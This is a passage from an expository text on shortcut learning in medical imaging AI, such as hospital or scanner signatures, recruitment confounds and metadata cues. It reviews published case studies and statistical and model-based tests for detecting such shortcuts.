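In ordinary three-fold cross-validation, each third of the patients, or fold, serves once as the test set, and one hospital's patients can be in all three folds. Howard and colleagues assign whole hospitals to folds instead, a method they call preserved-site cross-validation. The network never trains on slides from a hospital in its test fold. But a random assignment could put most of the positive cases in one fold, which would distort the score. Suppose six hospitals supply these cases:

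| Hospital | Positive cases | Negative cases |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 20 |
| C | 20 | 20 |
| D | 10 | 10 |
| E | 25 | 5 |
| F | 5 | 25 |

Putting A and E together would create a fold with 55 positive and 15 negative cases. If A goes with B, C with D and E with F, each fold has 30 of each. With many hospitals, a computer has to search for such an arrangement. One way to write the problem for k folds, with P positive and N negative cases in total, is:

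```
minimise   Σ over folds [ (positives in fold − P/k)² + (negatives in fold − N/k)² ]
subject to each hospital being in exactly one fold
```

The squared terms make this a quadratic programme, a standard type of optimisation problem. In 32 of the 58 prediction tasks Howard and colleagues tested, their method balanced the folds as well as ordinary cross-validation did. In seven tasks, it left a fold off balance by more than 10 patients. All seven involved colorectal cancer, for which fewer hospitals had supplied tissue. Like leave-one-site-out testing, the method is useful only when the split of positive and negative cases between sites is partial.

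### Which predictions survived

When Howard and colleagues kept each hospital's data in one fold, the AUC fell by an average of 0.069 across the 58 tasks. Ordinary cross-validation had suggested that networks could predict 56 of the characteristics, but for 20 of those they no longer did significantly better than chance. Some of the larger changes appear below.

| Characteristic predicted from the slide | AUC, ordinary cross-validation | AUC, each hospital in one fold |
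|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry, breast cancer | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| RHOA mutation, head and neck cancer | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| RNF43 mutation, colorectal cancer | 0.688 | 0.494 |
| ALK gene fusion, squamous cell lung cancer | 0.678 | 0.404 |
| Three years without progression, squamous cell lung cancer | 0.589 | 0.485 |
| Mucinous (mucus-producing) tumour, colorectal cancer | 0.788 | 0.712 |

Scores fell much less for characteristics that pathologists can see on a slide. The score did not change for grade (how abnormal the cells look) in head and neck cancer, and it hardly changed for the two main types of breast cancer. The networks could also still predict most of the mutations that Howard and colleagues rechecked from their earlier work, including TP53 in several cancers and BRAF in colorectal cancer. The networks had therefore learned some real links between genes and the appearance of tumours.

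The large drops in ancestry scores at unseen hospitals are more likely to come from a shortcut than from domain shift caused by unfamiliar stains. Unfamiliar stains should also make it harder for the network to judge grade or tumour type, but those scores barely moved. The shortcut explanation is less certain for rare mutations, where Howard and colleagues warn that a few patients can change the score by chance. Their method can also hide a real association if it exists at only one hospital.

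They checked the ancestry result at the University of Chicago, the only hospital whose breast cancer patients were mostly of African ancestry. Networks trained with ordinary cross-validation wrongly assigned African ancestry to image tiles from the hospital's European patients more often than networks trained without images from that hospital. A hospital shortcut would produce this pattern, but the comparison included only three European patients.

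*Biased data, biased AI* examined 8,579 TCGA slides from more than 140 institutions. Features from a network trained on images of everyday objects identified the institution with 70% accuracy, while features from a network of the same design trained to classify cancers in TCGA did so with over 86% accuracy. Training on TCGA may have strengthened the site signal, but if institutions supplied different mixes of cancers, features that separate cancers would also make the institutions easier to tell apart.

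### Autism and photographs of the retina

Positive and negative cases can also come from different sources within one hospital. In *Development of Deep Ensembles to Screen for Autism and Symptom Severity*, Kim, Hong and colleagues (2023) trained networks on retinal photographs from 479 autistic children and adolescents and 479 typically developing ones, matched for age and sex. All the photographs came from Severance Hospital in Seoul. On unseen participants, the networks had an AUC, sensitivity and specificity of 1.00, and they performed just as well on four-year-olds.

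The hospital's child psychiatry department recruited the autistic participants between April and October 2022. The other group's photographs came from the eye department's records and dated from December 2007 to February 2023. So many of them were probably years older than any photograph of an autistic participant, and cameras, settings and software can change in that time.

Staff also photographed the autistic participants in a dedicated space, which they had made "warm and welcoming", and the others in a general eye examination room, according to a passage from the study quoted in Thinking Person's Guide to Autism's *About Those “AI Can Diagnose Autism!” Claims* (2024). If so, the room matched the label for every participant, and a network that recognised the room would score 1.00 without learning anything about autism. The critic thinks the equipment probably differed too, but the quoted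 passage doesn't mention cameras.

Kim and colleagues cropped the top and bottom 10% of every photograph because most of those from the typically developing group had panels showing age, sex and examination date. Cropping removes the panels but not differences in lighting, focus or image processing.

They also blacked out the parts of each photograph that contributed least to the networks' predictions. The AUC was still 1.00 when only 10% of the image remained, an area around the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that the disc contains signs of autism, and they cite earlier studies that found a thinner layer of nerve fibres in autistic people's retinas. But a small area can also be enough to identify where an image came from, as the 8 × 8 squares from chest X-rays were.

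The networks did much worse when Kim and colleagues compared autistic participants with one another. The AUC for separating severe from milder autism was 0.74 when trained professionals assessed severity and 0.44 when it was measured with a questionnaire that caregivers usually complete. All these participants were recruited in 2022, so the networks should not have been able to use differences in room or period to tell them apart. The gap between these results and the AUC of 1.00 for detecting autism is suspicious, but severity may be harder to see than autism itself, and the networks had far fewer photographs to learn from.

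Kim and colleagues list the single hospital as a limitation, but add that it helped them control variation in how the photographs were taken. That benefit depends on both groups being photographed under the same conditions. The networks' confidence does not rule out shortcut learning either. They were nearly certain about their test photographs and much less certain about photographs of eye diseases from another data set. We would expect the same pattern from networks that had learned to recognise two rooms.

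Thinking Person's Guide to Autism also argues that perfect agreement with the diagnoses is implausible, because clinicians miss some autistic children and the networks should have found at least one in the comparison group. This argument is weaker than the one about the rooms, because Kim and colleagues tested on 15% of the participants, including about 72 typically developing children, and a group that small might contain no undiagnosed autistic child. The critic also has not shown that the networks used the room. A direct test would be to photograph new participants from both groups in the same room, with the same camera and over the same months.

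Claims of near-perfect accuracy still circulate. In Smithsonian Magazine's *This High Schooler Developed an AI Tool to Diagnose Autism and ADHD*, the inventor, Kang, says that separating autistic from neurotypical people "is not very difficult" because existing studies have come close to 100% accuracy. He then worked on telling autism from attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, which he considers harder.

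### Coughs and speech

Recruitment can create the same problem in sound recordings. *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening over simple symptoms checkers* (Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues, 2022) analysed coughs and speech from 67,842 people in Britain, 23,514 of whom had tested positive. The researchers recruited participants through the national testing service, used mainly by people with symptoms, and through a survey that tested a random sample of the population. Infected participants were therefore much more likely to have symptoms than uninfected ones.

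In an ordinary test, the classifier detected infection with an AUC of 0.846. When the researchers matched infected and uninfected participants on factors such as the symptoms they had reported, the AUC fell to 0.619, a loss of about two-thirds of the classifier's advantage over chance. Predictions from the reported symptoms alone did better than predictions from the audio.

Unlike a hospital's text marker, symptoms are caused by the infection. Matching on symptoms therefore removes some real information about the disease, and 0.619 measures roughly what the recordings add once the symptoms are known. But recruitment made the link between symptoms and infection unusually strong. Where many uninfected people also have colds, a classifier that relies on coughs will raise many false alarms.

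### Genes and long life

In genetics, the measuring device can be a chip that reads a person's DNA at hundreds of thousands of positions. Sebastiani, Solovieff and colleagues (2010), in *Genetic Signatures of Exceptional Longevity in Humans*, compared 1,055 centenarians with 1,267 controls. They reported that a model using 150 genetic variants identified centenarians in an independent set with 77% accuracy.

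The centenarians' and controls' DNA had been read with different mixes of chips, and other geneticists questioned this within days of publication. If one chip misreads a position and is used more for centenarians than for controls, the variant there will seem linked to long life. A study that searches hundreds of thousands of positions for the largest differences is likely to select such errors. Testing the result on an independent set does not expose these errors if its centenarians and controls also differ in the chips used.

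The researchers retracted the paper in 2011, citing technical errors in one type of chip and inadequate quality control. They maintained that their main findings still held, and published a new analysis in 2012 after another laboratory had checked the data and removed doubtful variants. The new model used 281 variants and had 89% sensitivity and specificity on the people used to build it. In an independent group, it had 60% sensitivity and 58% specificity, an accuracy of about 59%, compared with the 77% originally reported. Sensitivity reached 85% for people who had lived past 105, so some of the genetic signal may be real.

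## Testing the data for a shortcut

A table of chip type by group would have shown that the longevity study used different mixes of chips for centenarians and controls. Developers can make a table like this before they train a disease model. Some of the other tests below use a trained model's scores, but none requires developers to trust the model.

### Metadata tables and metadata-only classifiers

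Metadata are the recorded facts about an image, such as its hospital, scanner, date and file format. The first test is to count the positive and negative cases for each value of each field. The formula for the site-only baseline works for any field with two values, so it can also measure a split between two scanners at a hospital with balanced classes. Suppose such a hospital supplies 500 positive and 500 negative images. If 450 of the positives and 100 of the negatives came from a portable scanner, ranking the images by scanner gives an AUC of ½(1 + 0.9 − 0.2) = 0.85.

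Developers can test many fields at once with a metadata-only classifier, which they train to predict the diagnosis without the image and test on unseen patients. The file-header classifier for the brain-tumour benchmark is an example. A high score means that the circumstances in which an image was made predict the diagnosis, so an image model with a similar score may have learned only to recognise those circumstances.

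*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) analyzed 23,557 hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai Health System in New York, about 3% of which showed a fracture. A model that used only the images had an AUC of 0.78, while one that used only hospital variables, such as the scanner, the department and whether the order was a priority, reached 0.89. Adding the images to the hospital variables did not improve the AUC.

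Some hospital variables contain real clinical information. Order priority is an example, since doctors probably mark an order as a priority when they suspect a fracture. Fields that staff fill in after the diagnosis are a bigger problem, because the diagnosis can influence them. Badgeley and colleagues therefore left out variables such as the time a radiologist took to interpret the image.

Metadata can also be missing or wrong. Selby, González Solares and colleagues (2025), in *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, checked the header fields of X-rays from collections covering 39 centres. The field they examined for view direction gave it for only 56.5% of images, and 2.9% of those entries would have labelled a side view as frontal. Their software therefore reports properties measured from the images alongside the metadata. Developers should also count "missing"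 as a value, because one archive may have deleted a field that another kept. Even a balanced table doesn't rule out a shortcut, since the relevant difference may not be in the records.

### Removing or destroying the signs of disease

Developers can also train a classifier on images with the diseased area hidden, as Maguolo and Nanni did by covering the lungs. If the classifier still beats chance on unseen images, something other than the visible disease separates the classes. This shows that a shortcut is available, but a model trained on whole images may not use it.

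A neural network can classify images better than chance from a tiny piece of background. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (Erukude, Joshi and Shamir, 2024) describes earlier experiments with 20 × 20 pixel squares from the corners of images. The squares look blank, but a network trained on them identified the person in 87.8% of photographs from one face collection, compared with 3.6% for guessing. For a collection of endoscopy images, a network identified the correct class 30.8% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

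Some images have no blank background, so Erukude and colleagues also altered the whole image. A median filter smooths an image by replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbours, and a wavelet transform separates coarse from fine detail at each position. The researchers expected these changes to damage the visible content more than the traces left by the imaging process. They suspect a shortcut if a network trained and tested on the altered images is about as accurate as one trained and tested on the originals, or more accurate. The table gives the accuracy for five of their six data sets.

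| Data set | Original | Wavelet transform | Median filter | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs (Imagenette) | 59% | 50% | 55% | 49.5% |
| Everyday photographs (Natural Images) | 85% | 72.8% | 81.6% | 70.6% |
| Lung CT | 70% | 69% | 69% | 70.5% |
| Objects on a turntable (COIL-20) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Faces (Yale) | 70% | 80% | 70% | 80% |

The lung CT result is consistent with a shortcut, but also with signs of disease that survive smoothing. The rise for the Yale faces means little because the test set was 15% of 165 photographs, so ten percentage points is two or three photographs. Removing the diseased area, when possible, is a better test because developers can compare the result with chance. Erukude and colleagues warn that a negative result from their method does not show that a data set is free of bias.

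Covering a lesion can itself create a shortcut, because only the positive images then have a covered patch. *Intrinsic Bias Identification on Medical Image Datasets* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by cutting every image into tiles and discarding those that contain a lesion. The network scores the remaining tiles separately, and each training step uses only the tile with the most confident score. Since the network never receives the whole image, it cannot learn the position or shape of the missing part.

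This method requires someone to mark the lesions, and disease can also affect tissue outside the marked area. Zhang and colleagues give inflammation as an example of a bias, because it appears in most positive images but doctors cannot use it to diagnose cancer. If a tumour caused the inflammation, however, the classifier is detecting an effect of the disease rather than a difference between hospitals. When accuracy is above chance, researchers therefore still need to find out what the classifier used.

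### Shortcut detectives

A "shortcut detective" is a network trained to respond to only one image property. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* built one for sharpness and one for contrast, using 46,894 normal chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. It divided the X-rays at random into two equal groups, changed the property in one group and trained a network to tell the groups apart. Because all the X-rays were normal, the network could not use signs of disease.

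The researchers then tested each detective network on COVID-19 X-rays from Henry Ford Health, where the positive and negative cases came from the same hospitals and months. In the first test, on the original X-rays, the AUC for separating positive from negative cases had to be close to 0.5, so a network that also responded to COVID-19 would fail. The AUC for five network designs was between 0.47 and 0.56. In the second test, the researchers changed the sharpness or contrast of one class, and the network had to separate the classes almost perfectly. The AUC was 1.00 when they altered the positive class and 0.00 when they altered the negative class, which is equally good separation in the opposite direction.

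The researchers ran the certified detectives on COVIDx, the collection released by the COVID-Net developers, and on three collections curated by medical professionals. They also trained one COVID-19 model on COVIDx and another on the Henry Ford data, and tested both on the other three collections.

| Collection | Sharpness detective, AUC | Contrast detective, AUC | COVID-19 model trained on COVIDx, AUC | COVID-19 model trained on Henry Ford data, AUC |
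|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 0.84 | 0.81 | 1.00 (internal) | |
| University of Wisconsin | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| BIMCV | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| MIDRC | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.75 |

The Henry Ford model's internal AUC was 0.78, so its performance hardly changed on data from elsewhere, whereas the COVIDx model lost most of its advantage over chance. The detectives show that sharpness and contrast differed between the classes in COVIDx, but these differences may not have caused the whole loss. An earlier version of COVIDx took its positive and negative cases from different collections, which could differ in many other ways.

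A low score rules out only the property that the detective was built to find, so the BIMCV results don't rule out shortcuts from text markers or patient position, for example. The detectives also learned from artificial changes, so they may miss differences in sharpness or contrast that take another form. It isn't clear how far from 0.5 an AUC must be to count as a warning. The researchers treat an AUC of 0.56 for contrast in BIMCV as a sign of no shortcut, although the contrast detectives scored only 0.47 to 0.49 in the first exam.

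### Matched test groups

Developers can test a trained model on positive and negative cases that are otherwise alike. Badgeley and colleagues kept all 207 fracture X-rays from their test set and used a list of variables to pair each with the most similar fracture-free X-ray still available. They repeated the pairing with longer lists, without retraining the image model.

| Fracture-free X-rays in the test | AUC |
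|---|---|
| All of them | 0.78 |
| Random selection | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also matched on body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also matched on hospital variables | 0.52 |

The last result has a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.58, so the model did no better than chance. A table in a 2018 preprint of the study by Badgeley, Zech and colleagues shows that performance fell because false alarms rose, from 49 of 209 fracture-free X-rays in the random test to 128 of 204 in the fully matched test. The model detected about three-quarters of the fractures in both tests, as expected, because the fracture X-rays were the same. The model had been giving high scores to patients whose symptoms and hospital records resembled those of fracture patients.

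Badgeley and colleagues conclude that the model predicted fractures indirectly, through these variables. Their evidence is good, but the model was also poorly suited to detecting fractures. They used a network trained on images of everyday objects to reduce each X-ray to ten numbers, and the scanner was the best predictor of eight of them. A network trained fully on hip X-rays might have learned more about fractures from the same data.

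They also matched the test cases for a hip-fracture model that Gale and colleagues had trained on Australian emergency patients. Its AUC was 0.99 in both the random and the fully matched tests, so matching does not by itself lower a good model's score. But the Australian data had fewer variables to match on, so this test was less demanding.

The result depends on which variables are used for matching. Matching the New York patients on age and sex alone would have made the model look sound. Matching on consequences of the disease, such as the symptoms in the cough study, can hide real skill.

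### Permutation and confounder tests

Matching discards most of the negative cases. Permutation tests keep them all and use shuffled data to show what a model would score by chance. Chaibub Neto (2018), in *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding*, describes a restricted version for data with a known confounder. The null hypothesis is that the model has not learned the disease. When the confounder is the site, the procedure is:

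1. Shuffle the diagnoses among patients from the same site, separately in the training and test sets.
2. Retrain the model on the shuffled data and record its AUC.
3. Repeat many times. The p-value is the share of these AUCs that are at least as high as the real one.

Shuffling the diagnoses within each site breaks any direct link between image and diagnosis but preserves the site's disease rate, so a model can still score well by recognising the site. In one simulated data set with a strong confounder, the AUCs were close to 0.9 with shuffled diagnoses and about 0.98 with the real ones, so the model had learned the disease as well as the confounder. In another data set with no disease signal, the AUC with the real diagnoses was about 0.75, well within the range for shuffled diagnoses (p = 0.59).

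In an example small enough to work by hand, site A has three diseased patients and one healthy one, and site B has one diseased patient and three healthy ones. A "site model" scores every patient from A as 1 and every patient from B as 0, while a "disease model" scores every diseased patient as 1 and every healthy one as 0. These scores stay fixed when the labels are rearranged within each site, so neither model has to be retrained. The one healthy label at A can go to any of the four patients there, and the one diseased label at B can go to any of the four there, which makes 16 arrangements.

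The site model has an AUC of 0.75 in all 16 arrangements of the labels, so p = 1. The disease model has an AUC of 1 with the real labels, 0.75 in six other arrangements and 0.5 in the remaining nine, so p = 1/16, or about 0.06. That is the lowest possible p-value with so few patients.

Chaibub Neto also proposed using the average shuffled AUC to measure how much the model had learned from the confounder. Chaibub Neto, Tummalacherla and colleagues (2019), in *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders*, later showed that this measure is biased. For a linear model with standardised variables, the average association after shuffling is:

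```
(effect of site on image) × r  +  (effect of disease on image) × r²
```

Here r is the correlation between site and diagnosis. Only the first term comes from the confounder. The second is present even if the site has no effect on the image, because shuffling preserves the difference in disease rates. In the example, the disease model ignores the site, yet its average shuffled AUC is 0.625. The p-value for learning the disease does not depend on this measure.

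Chaibub Neto and colleagues instead recommend checking whether the scores are related to the confounder among patients with the same diagnosis. Spisak (2022), in *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models*, developed a permutation test for this, the partial confounder test, together with a full confounder test. Their null hypotheses are:

```
partial:  score is independent of site, given the diagnosis
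full:     score is independent of diagnosis, given the site
```

Two null hypotheses can be tested. The first is that the model's scores don't depend on the site among patients with the same diagnosis. Rejecting it means that the scores depend on the site in a way the diagnosis doesn't explain. The second is that the scores don't depend on the diagnosis among patients from the same site. Rejecting it means that the site alone doesn't explain the model's success.

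The partial test does not require retraining the model. Spisak's software first estimates how likely each site is for each diagnosis, then reshuffles the site labels many times, favouring arrangements that preserve this relationship. The p-value is the share of reshuffles in which the site labels explain at least as much of the variation in the scores as the real labels do.

A simple version for the eight patients shuffles the site labels among patients with the same diagnosis, which again gives 16 arrangements. Shuffling diagnoses within sites, as before, tests the full hypothesis.

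| Model | p, partial hypothesis | p, full hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Site model | 1/16 | 1 |
| Disease model | 1 | 1/16 |

In simulations with 1,000 cases, the partial test detected a confounder at least 94% of the time when the confounder explained about 4% of the variation in the scores. Spisak also applied the test to a model that predicted autism from the functional brain scans of 866 people in ABIDE. The imaging centre explained 1.9% of the variation in diagnosis but 16.9% of the variation in the model's predictions, and the test rejected the hypothesis of no bias (p < 0.0001). After adjustment with ComBat, the centre still explained 5% of the variation in predictions, and the test again rejected that hypothesis (p = 0.009).

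The partial test can reject even when the model doesn't use a shortcut. If site A's diseased patients are sicker than site B's, a model that detects only the disease may give them higher scores. The scores would then differ by site among patients with the same diagnosis.

### Which tests work under a complete split

Suppose instead that all four diseased patients come from A and all four healthy ones from B. Patients at the same site then have the same diagnosis, and patients with the same diagnosis come from the same site, so shuffling diagnoses within a site or site labels within a diagnosis changes nothing. Both p-values are 1 for any model, whether it detects the disease perfectly or recognises only the hospital. The partial test's p-value is especially easy to misread as evidence that the model ignores the site. Spisak's proof that the p-values are valid requires every reshuffled arrangement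 to be possible given the diagnoses, and a complete split violates that condition.

Matching on site fails for the same reason, since site A has no healthy patients to pair with its diseased ones. Software that selects the most similar patient will still return a healthy patient from site B, so developers need to check that the matched groups have the same mix of sites.

Metadata tables, metadata-only classifiers, tests on images without the diseased area, and shortcut detectives still work when no site has both classes, because they compare all the positive cases with all the negative ones. A metadata-only classifier that includes the hospital's name will automatically score 1, so developers learn more by leaving the name out and testing whether scanner settings, dates or file formats also separate the classes.

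## Testing what a trained model relies on

A model encodes the site if a probe can read the site from its internal features, and it uses the site if changing only the site signature would change its disease scores. Suppose a network reduces each image to a disease feature d and a site feature s, and its final layer outputs d as the score. A probe on the two features would identify the hospital, even though the hospital has no effect on the score. If the final layer instead computes d + 4s, as in the earlier two-feature example, the score depends heavily on the hospital. The probe gives the same result in both cases because the features are the same.

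Encoding is also very common. Rahbar could read the site from an untrained brain-scan network, so a test for encoding alone would flag many harmless models. Combining several such tests doesn't solve the problem. Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *SHORTKIT-ML*, present software with more than 20 detectors and treat a shortcut as present when

```
I(E; A | Y) > 0
```

Here E stands for the model's features, A for an attribute such as sex or site, Y for the diagnosis, and I for the information that E and A share once Y is known. The network that scores images by d alone meets this definition, although it does not use the site.

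When Cajas and colleagues ran 12 of the detectors on artificial features that contained no signal about the attribute, three gave a false alarm every time. Requiring at least seven of the 12 to agree removed the false alarms. Because three always gave an alarm, this meant at least four of the other nine had to agree. On chest X-rays from CheXpert, three to five detectors from a more reliable set of ten flagged the patient's sex in each of seven networks. This is evidence that the networks encode sex, but not that a diagnosis based on their features would depend on it.

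### Varying how strongly a model encodes an attribute

In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023), Brown, Tomasev and colleagues trained many versions of a model, each encoding an attribute to a different degree. If the model relies on the attribute, its pattern of errors should change with how strongly the attribute is encoded. They studied age and race, but developers could apply the same procedure to sites.

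The main example is a network that detects effusion (fluid around the lungs) in the NIH chest X-rays. A probe on its features predicted patients' ages with an average error of 11.9 years, compared with 13.6 years for always guessing the mean age and 6.4 years for a network trained to predict age. The effusion network therefore encoded some information about age. Its sensitivity and false-positive rate also varied with age, but that alone doesn't show that the encoding caused the variation.

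To test this, Brown and colleagues gave the network a second output that predicts age. They multiplied the training signal from that output by a factor λ before it reached the features that both outputs share:

```
change to shared features ∝ disease gradient + λ × age gradient
```

A positive λ makes the features encode age more strongly, and a negative λ removes information about age. The experiment used 25 values of λ with five random starts for each, giving 125 networks. For every network, it measured the error of an age probe and how steeply sensitivity and the false-positive rate change with age. A high probe error means that the features encode age weakly. If the network uses age as a shortcut, networks with higher probe errors should have smaller differences between age groups, which gives a negative correlation.

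They checked the method by removing some patients from the training data to make the age gap between patients with and without effusion larger or close to zero.

| Training data | Age gap between classes | Average AUC | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | close to 0 | 0.883 | 0.116 | 0.22 |
| Original | 3.1 years | 0.882 | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | 0.901 | −0.668 | below 0.001 |

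The correlation strengthened with the age gap, as expected. The same experiment shows that a probe reveals little about whether a network uses the age information it encodes. Among networks that encoded age about equally well, with probe errors between 8.5 and 9.5 years, performance differed by about 1.6% per decade of age for those trained on balanced data and 47% for those trained on biased data.

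Brown and colleagues also examined a skin-disease model that was less sensitive to acne in older patients. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, and the model encoded age strongly. The correlation was −0.177 (p = 0.07), so they concluded that a shortcut was probably not the main cause. This conclusion is shaky because −0.177 is close to the −0.224 that they treat as evidence of a shortcut for effusion.

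The method detects a shortcut but doesn't measure how much harm the shortcut does. It also works only if changing λ widely varies how much information about the attribute the network encodes. Removing that information may also remove signs of disease. In the original effusion data, networks that encoded less age information were slightly fairer but also less accurate.

To test for reliance on site, developers would replace age with the hospital and compare error rates between hospitals. They cannot make this comparison, or measure worst-group accuracy, when all positive cases come from different hospitals than the negative cases. The hospital and diagnosis labels are also identical in training, so a negative λ would push the network to discard the information it needs to fit the diagnosis.

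### Comparing the directions for disease and site

A cheaper method, from *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025), examines a single trained network. The final layer of most classifiers multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, so the weights define a direction in the space of features along which the disease score rises. The researchers freeze the features, train another final layer to identify the scanner, and measure the angle between the two sets of weights w and v:

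```
cos(w, v) = (w · v) / (‖w‖ ‖v‖)
```

A value near 0 means the two classifiers use different combinations of features, and a value near 1 or −1 means they use nearly the same combination. Before the comparison, the researchers keep only the directions in which the features vary most, taking at least 50 and enough to cover 99% of the variation.

They tested the method on a network that identifies which of four standard views of a fetus an ultrasound image shows, with 95.8% accuracy. A probe identified the scanner from the same features with an AUC of 0.914, but the weights for predicting the view had little correlation with those for predicting the scanner. The correlation stayed low even in a network trained to predict both, where the AUC for the scanner was 0.997.

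To create a shortcut, the researchers partially split the labels by scanner, selecting images so that about 70% of those for each view came from one scanner. The weights for view and scanner became more closely aligned, but they stayed unaligned in a balanced set with 300 images per combination of view and scanner.

This alignment is limited evidence that the view classifier uses scanner information. When view and scanner are associated, a scanner classifier can use the view as a clue to the scanner, so its weights may align with those of a view classifier that relies only on anatomy. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell from the correlation which classifier uses information about the other's task. Training the scanner classifier on images with the same mix of views from each scanner would remove much of this ambiguity. When all positive cases come from one site and all negative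 cases from another, the disease and site classifiers learn from identical labels. If they are trained in the same way on the same features, they end up with the same weights and a cosine of 1, even if the features contain only signs of disease.

A low correlation isn't conclusive either. Suppose two features each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and that changing the scanner raises the first by 1 unit and the second by 2. The best linear scanner classifier gives all its weight to the second feature. A disease classifier that uses only the first feature has a weight vector with a cosine of 0 to the scanner classifier's, yet its average score differs between scanners by one standard deviation. Spisak's partial confounder test, described earlier, can detect this kind of dependence.

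The researchers also examined SA-SonoNet, a published model that predicts premature birth from ultrasound images of the cervix. Its weights correlated moderately with those of a probe for cervical length, an established sign of risk, and only weakly with those for the scanner. They also correlated moderately with the weights for pixel spacing, a property of how the image was made. SA-SonoNet receives pixel spacing as an input to help it estimate physical size, so this correlation may be legitimate, but it means the model isn't independent of image acquisition. Birth weight had a strong correlation, but the researchers dismissed it because the features barely predicted birth weight (AUC 0.61), so that probe's weights meant little.

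### Changing the site and keeping the biology

The most direct way to test whether a model relies on the site signature is to change the signature in an image without altering the patient's anatomy, then compare the scores. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, used this test to find which of their networks had learned a shortcut. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, with a hospital tag on every training image of children before puberty. They added the tag to X-rays that a network had placed in other age groups. They counted the network as relying on the tag if it switched its answer to "before puberty" more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time.

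The marker swaps in the COVID-19 study by DeGrave and colleagues work the same way. Such edits suit small, visible objects, but making an X-ray look as if it came from another scanner is much harder. Image translation, which DeGrave and colleagues also used, doesn't solve this under a complete split, because it changes signs of disease along with signs of the site.

Scanning the same specimen on several machines avoids this problem. Pathology is well suited to this because a laboratory can scan one glass slide on any number of machines. *SCORPION* (2025) provides 480 matching regions from 48 slides, each scanned on five machines, for a total of 2,400 image patches. The five patches from each region show the same tissue and stain, so any difference in a model's output comes from the scanner or from small errors in aligning the images.

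*Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (2025) compared the cancer grades three models gave to the same slides scanned on three machines. It measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. For a standard prostate cancer grade, the three models' average kappas between scanners were 0.956, 0.929 and 0.905. Most slides received the same grade on every scanner, and most of the others moved by one step. These models therefore depend little on which of the three scanners is used. But every scan of a slide shows the same stain, so the test can't show whether the models respond to differences between laboratories.

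Developers who compare scanners to find a site shortcut should also report the average difference in scores with its sign. If scanner A supplied the positive training cases, a model using the shortcut should score nearly every specimen higher on A. *UWarp* (2025) ran a model that predicts breast cancer's response to chemotherapy on 50 samples, each scanned five times. It compared scanners by the correlation between their scores and by the average absolute difference. If a model added 0.3 to every score from one scanner, the correlation would still be 1, although many patients might cross the decision threshold. The absolute difference would reveal the change but not which scanner's scores were higher.

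This test works under a complete split because it compares each specimen with itself. In the two-feature example, moving a patient's image from hospital B to hospital A raises the site feature by 4 on average, and therefore the model's log odds of disease by 16, while having the disease raises them by only 1. A few paired scans would be enough to show that such a model relies on the site feature, if the scanner causes most of the difference between the hospitals.

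Paired scans can also show whether a correction works. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) reports that a training penalty, applied with three types of scanner, improved generalisation across six test scanners by 27%. Paired data are harder to collect for X-rays and CT because every extra scan exposes the patient to radiation.

### What saliency maps can find

Saliency maps require no site labels, paired scans or suspected cue. The simplest kind shows how sensitive the model's score is to each pixel. A variant called SmoothGrad averages this sensitivity over several noisy copies of the image. Expected Gradients, the method used in the COVID-19 study, also uses reference images. Grad-CAM, another common method, produces a coarser map from one of the network's last layers.

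A small cue is easier to see on a saliency map than a diffuse one. Suppose a text marker and a scanner's overall brightness each add the same amount to the score of a 224 × 224 image. If the marker covers 20 × 20 pixels, its effect is spread over 400 pixels, while the effect of brightness is spread over all 50,176. The marker's effect per pixel is then about 125 times as large, so the marker appears as a bright spot while brightness adds only a faint signal across the whole map. Noise and compression also leave traces throughout the image, including in the lungs or the tumour. A map that highlights the lungs therefore can't show whether the network detected disease there or texture left by the scanner.

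A bright area outside the lesion on a heatmap does not prove that a model uses a shortcut. Bai, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Classification* that vision transformers, a type of image network, rely on background shortcuts. They divided breast ultrasound images into patches and compared each patch's features with the summary the network uses for diagnosis. The most similar patches could lie outside the lesion. But similarity does not show that a patch affected the diagnosis, and they cite evidence that transformers can store information about the whole image in irrelevant patches. Altering the background and checking whether the score changes would be a better test.

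Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps from normal networks and networks with known shortcuts. The shortcuts were a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background, and the images were hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. When a hand X-ray contained the tag, maps from networks that relied on it resembled an ideal map of the tag, with similarity scores of 0.65 to 0.81 (identical images score 1). Maps from networks that did not rely on the tag still scored 0.46 to 0.61, so a user could easily see a shortcut that wasn't there. For dog photographs, the plain gradient map matched the tag slightly better in the normal networks (0.76) than in the networks that used it (0.71). None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

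They then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model, and some received a warning about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, warning |
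|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
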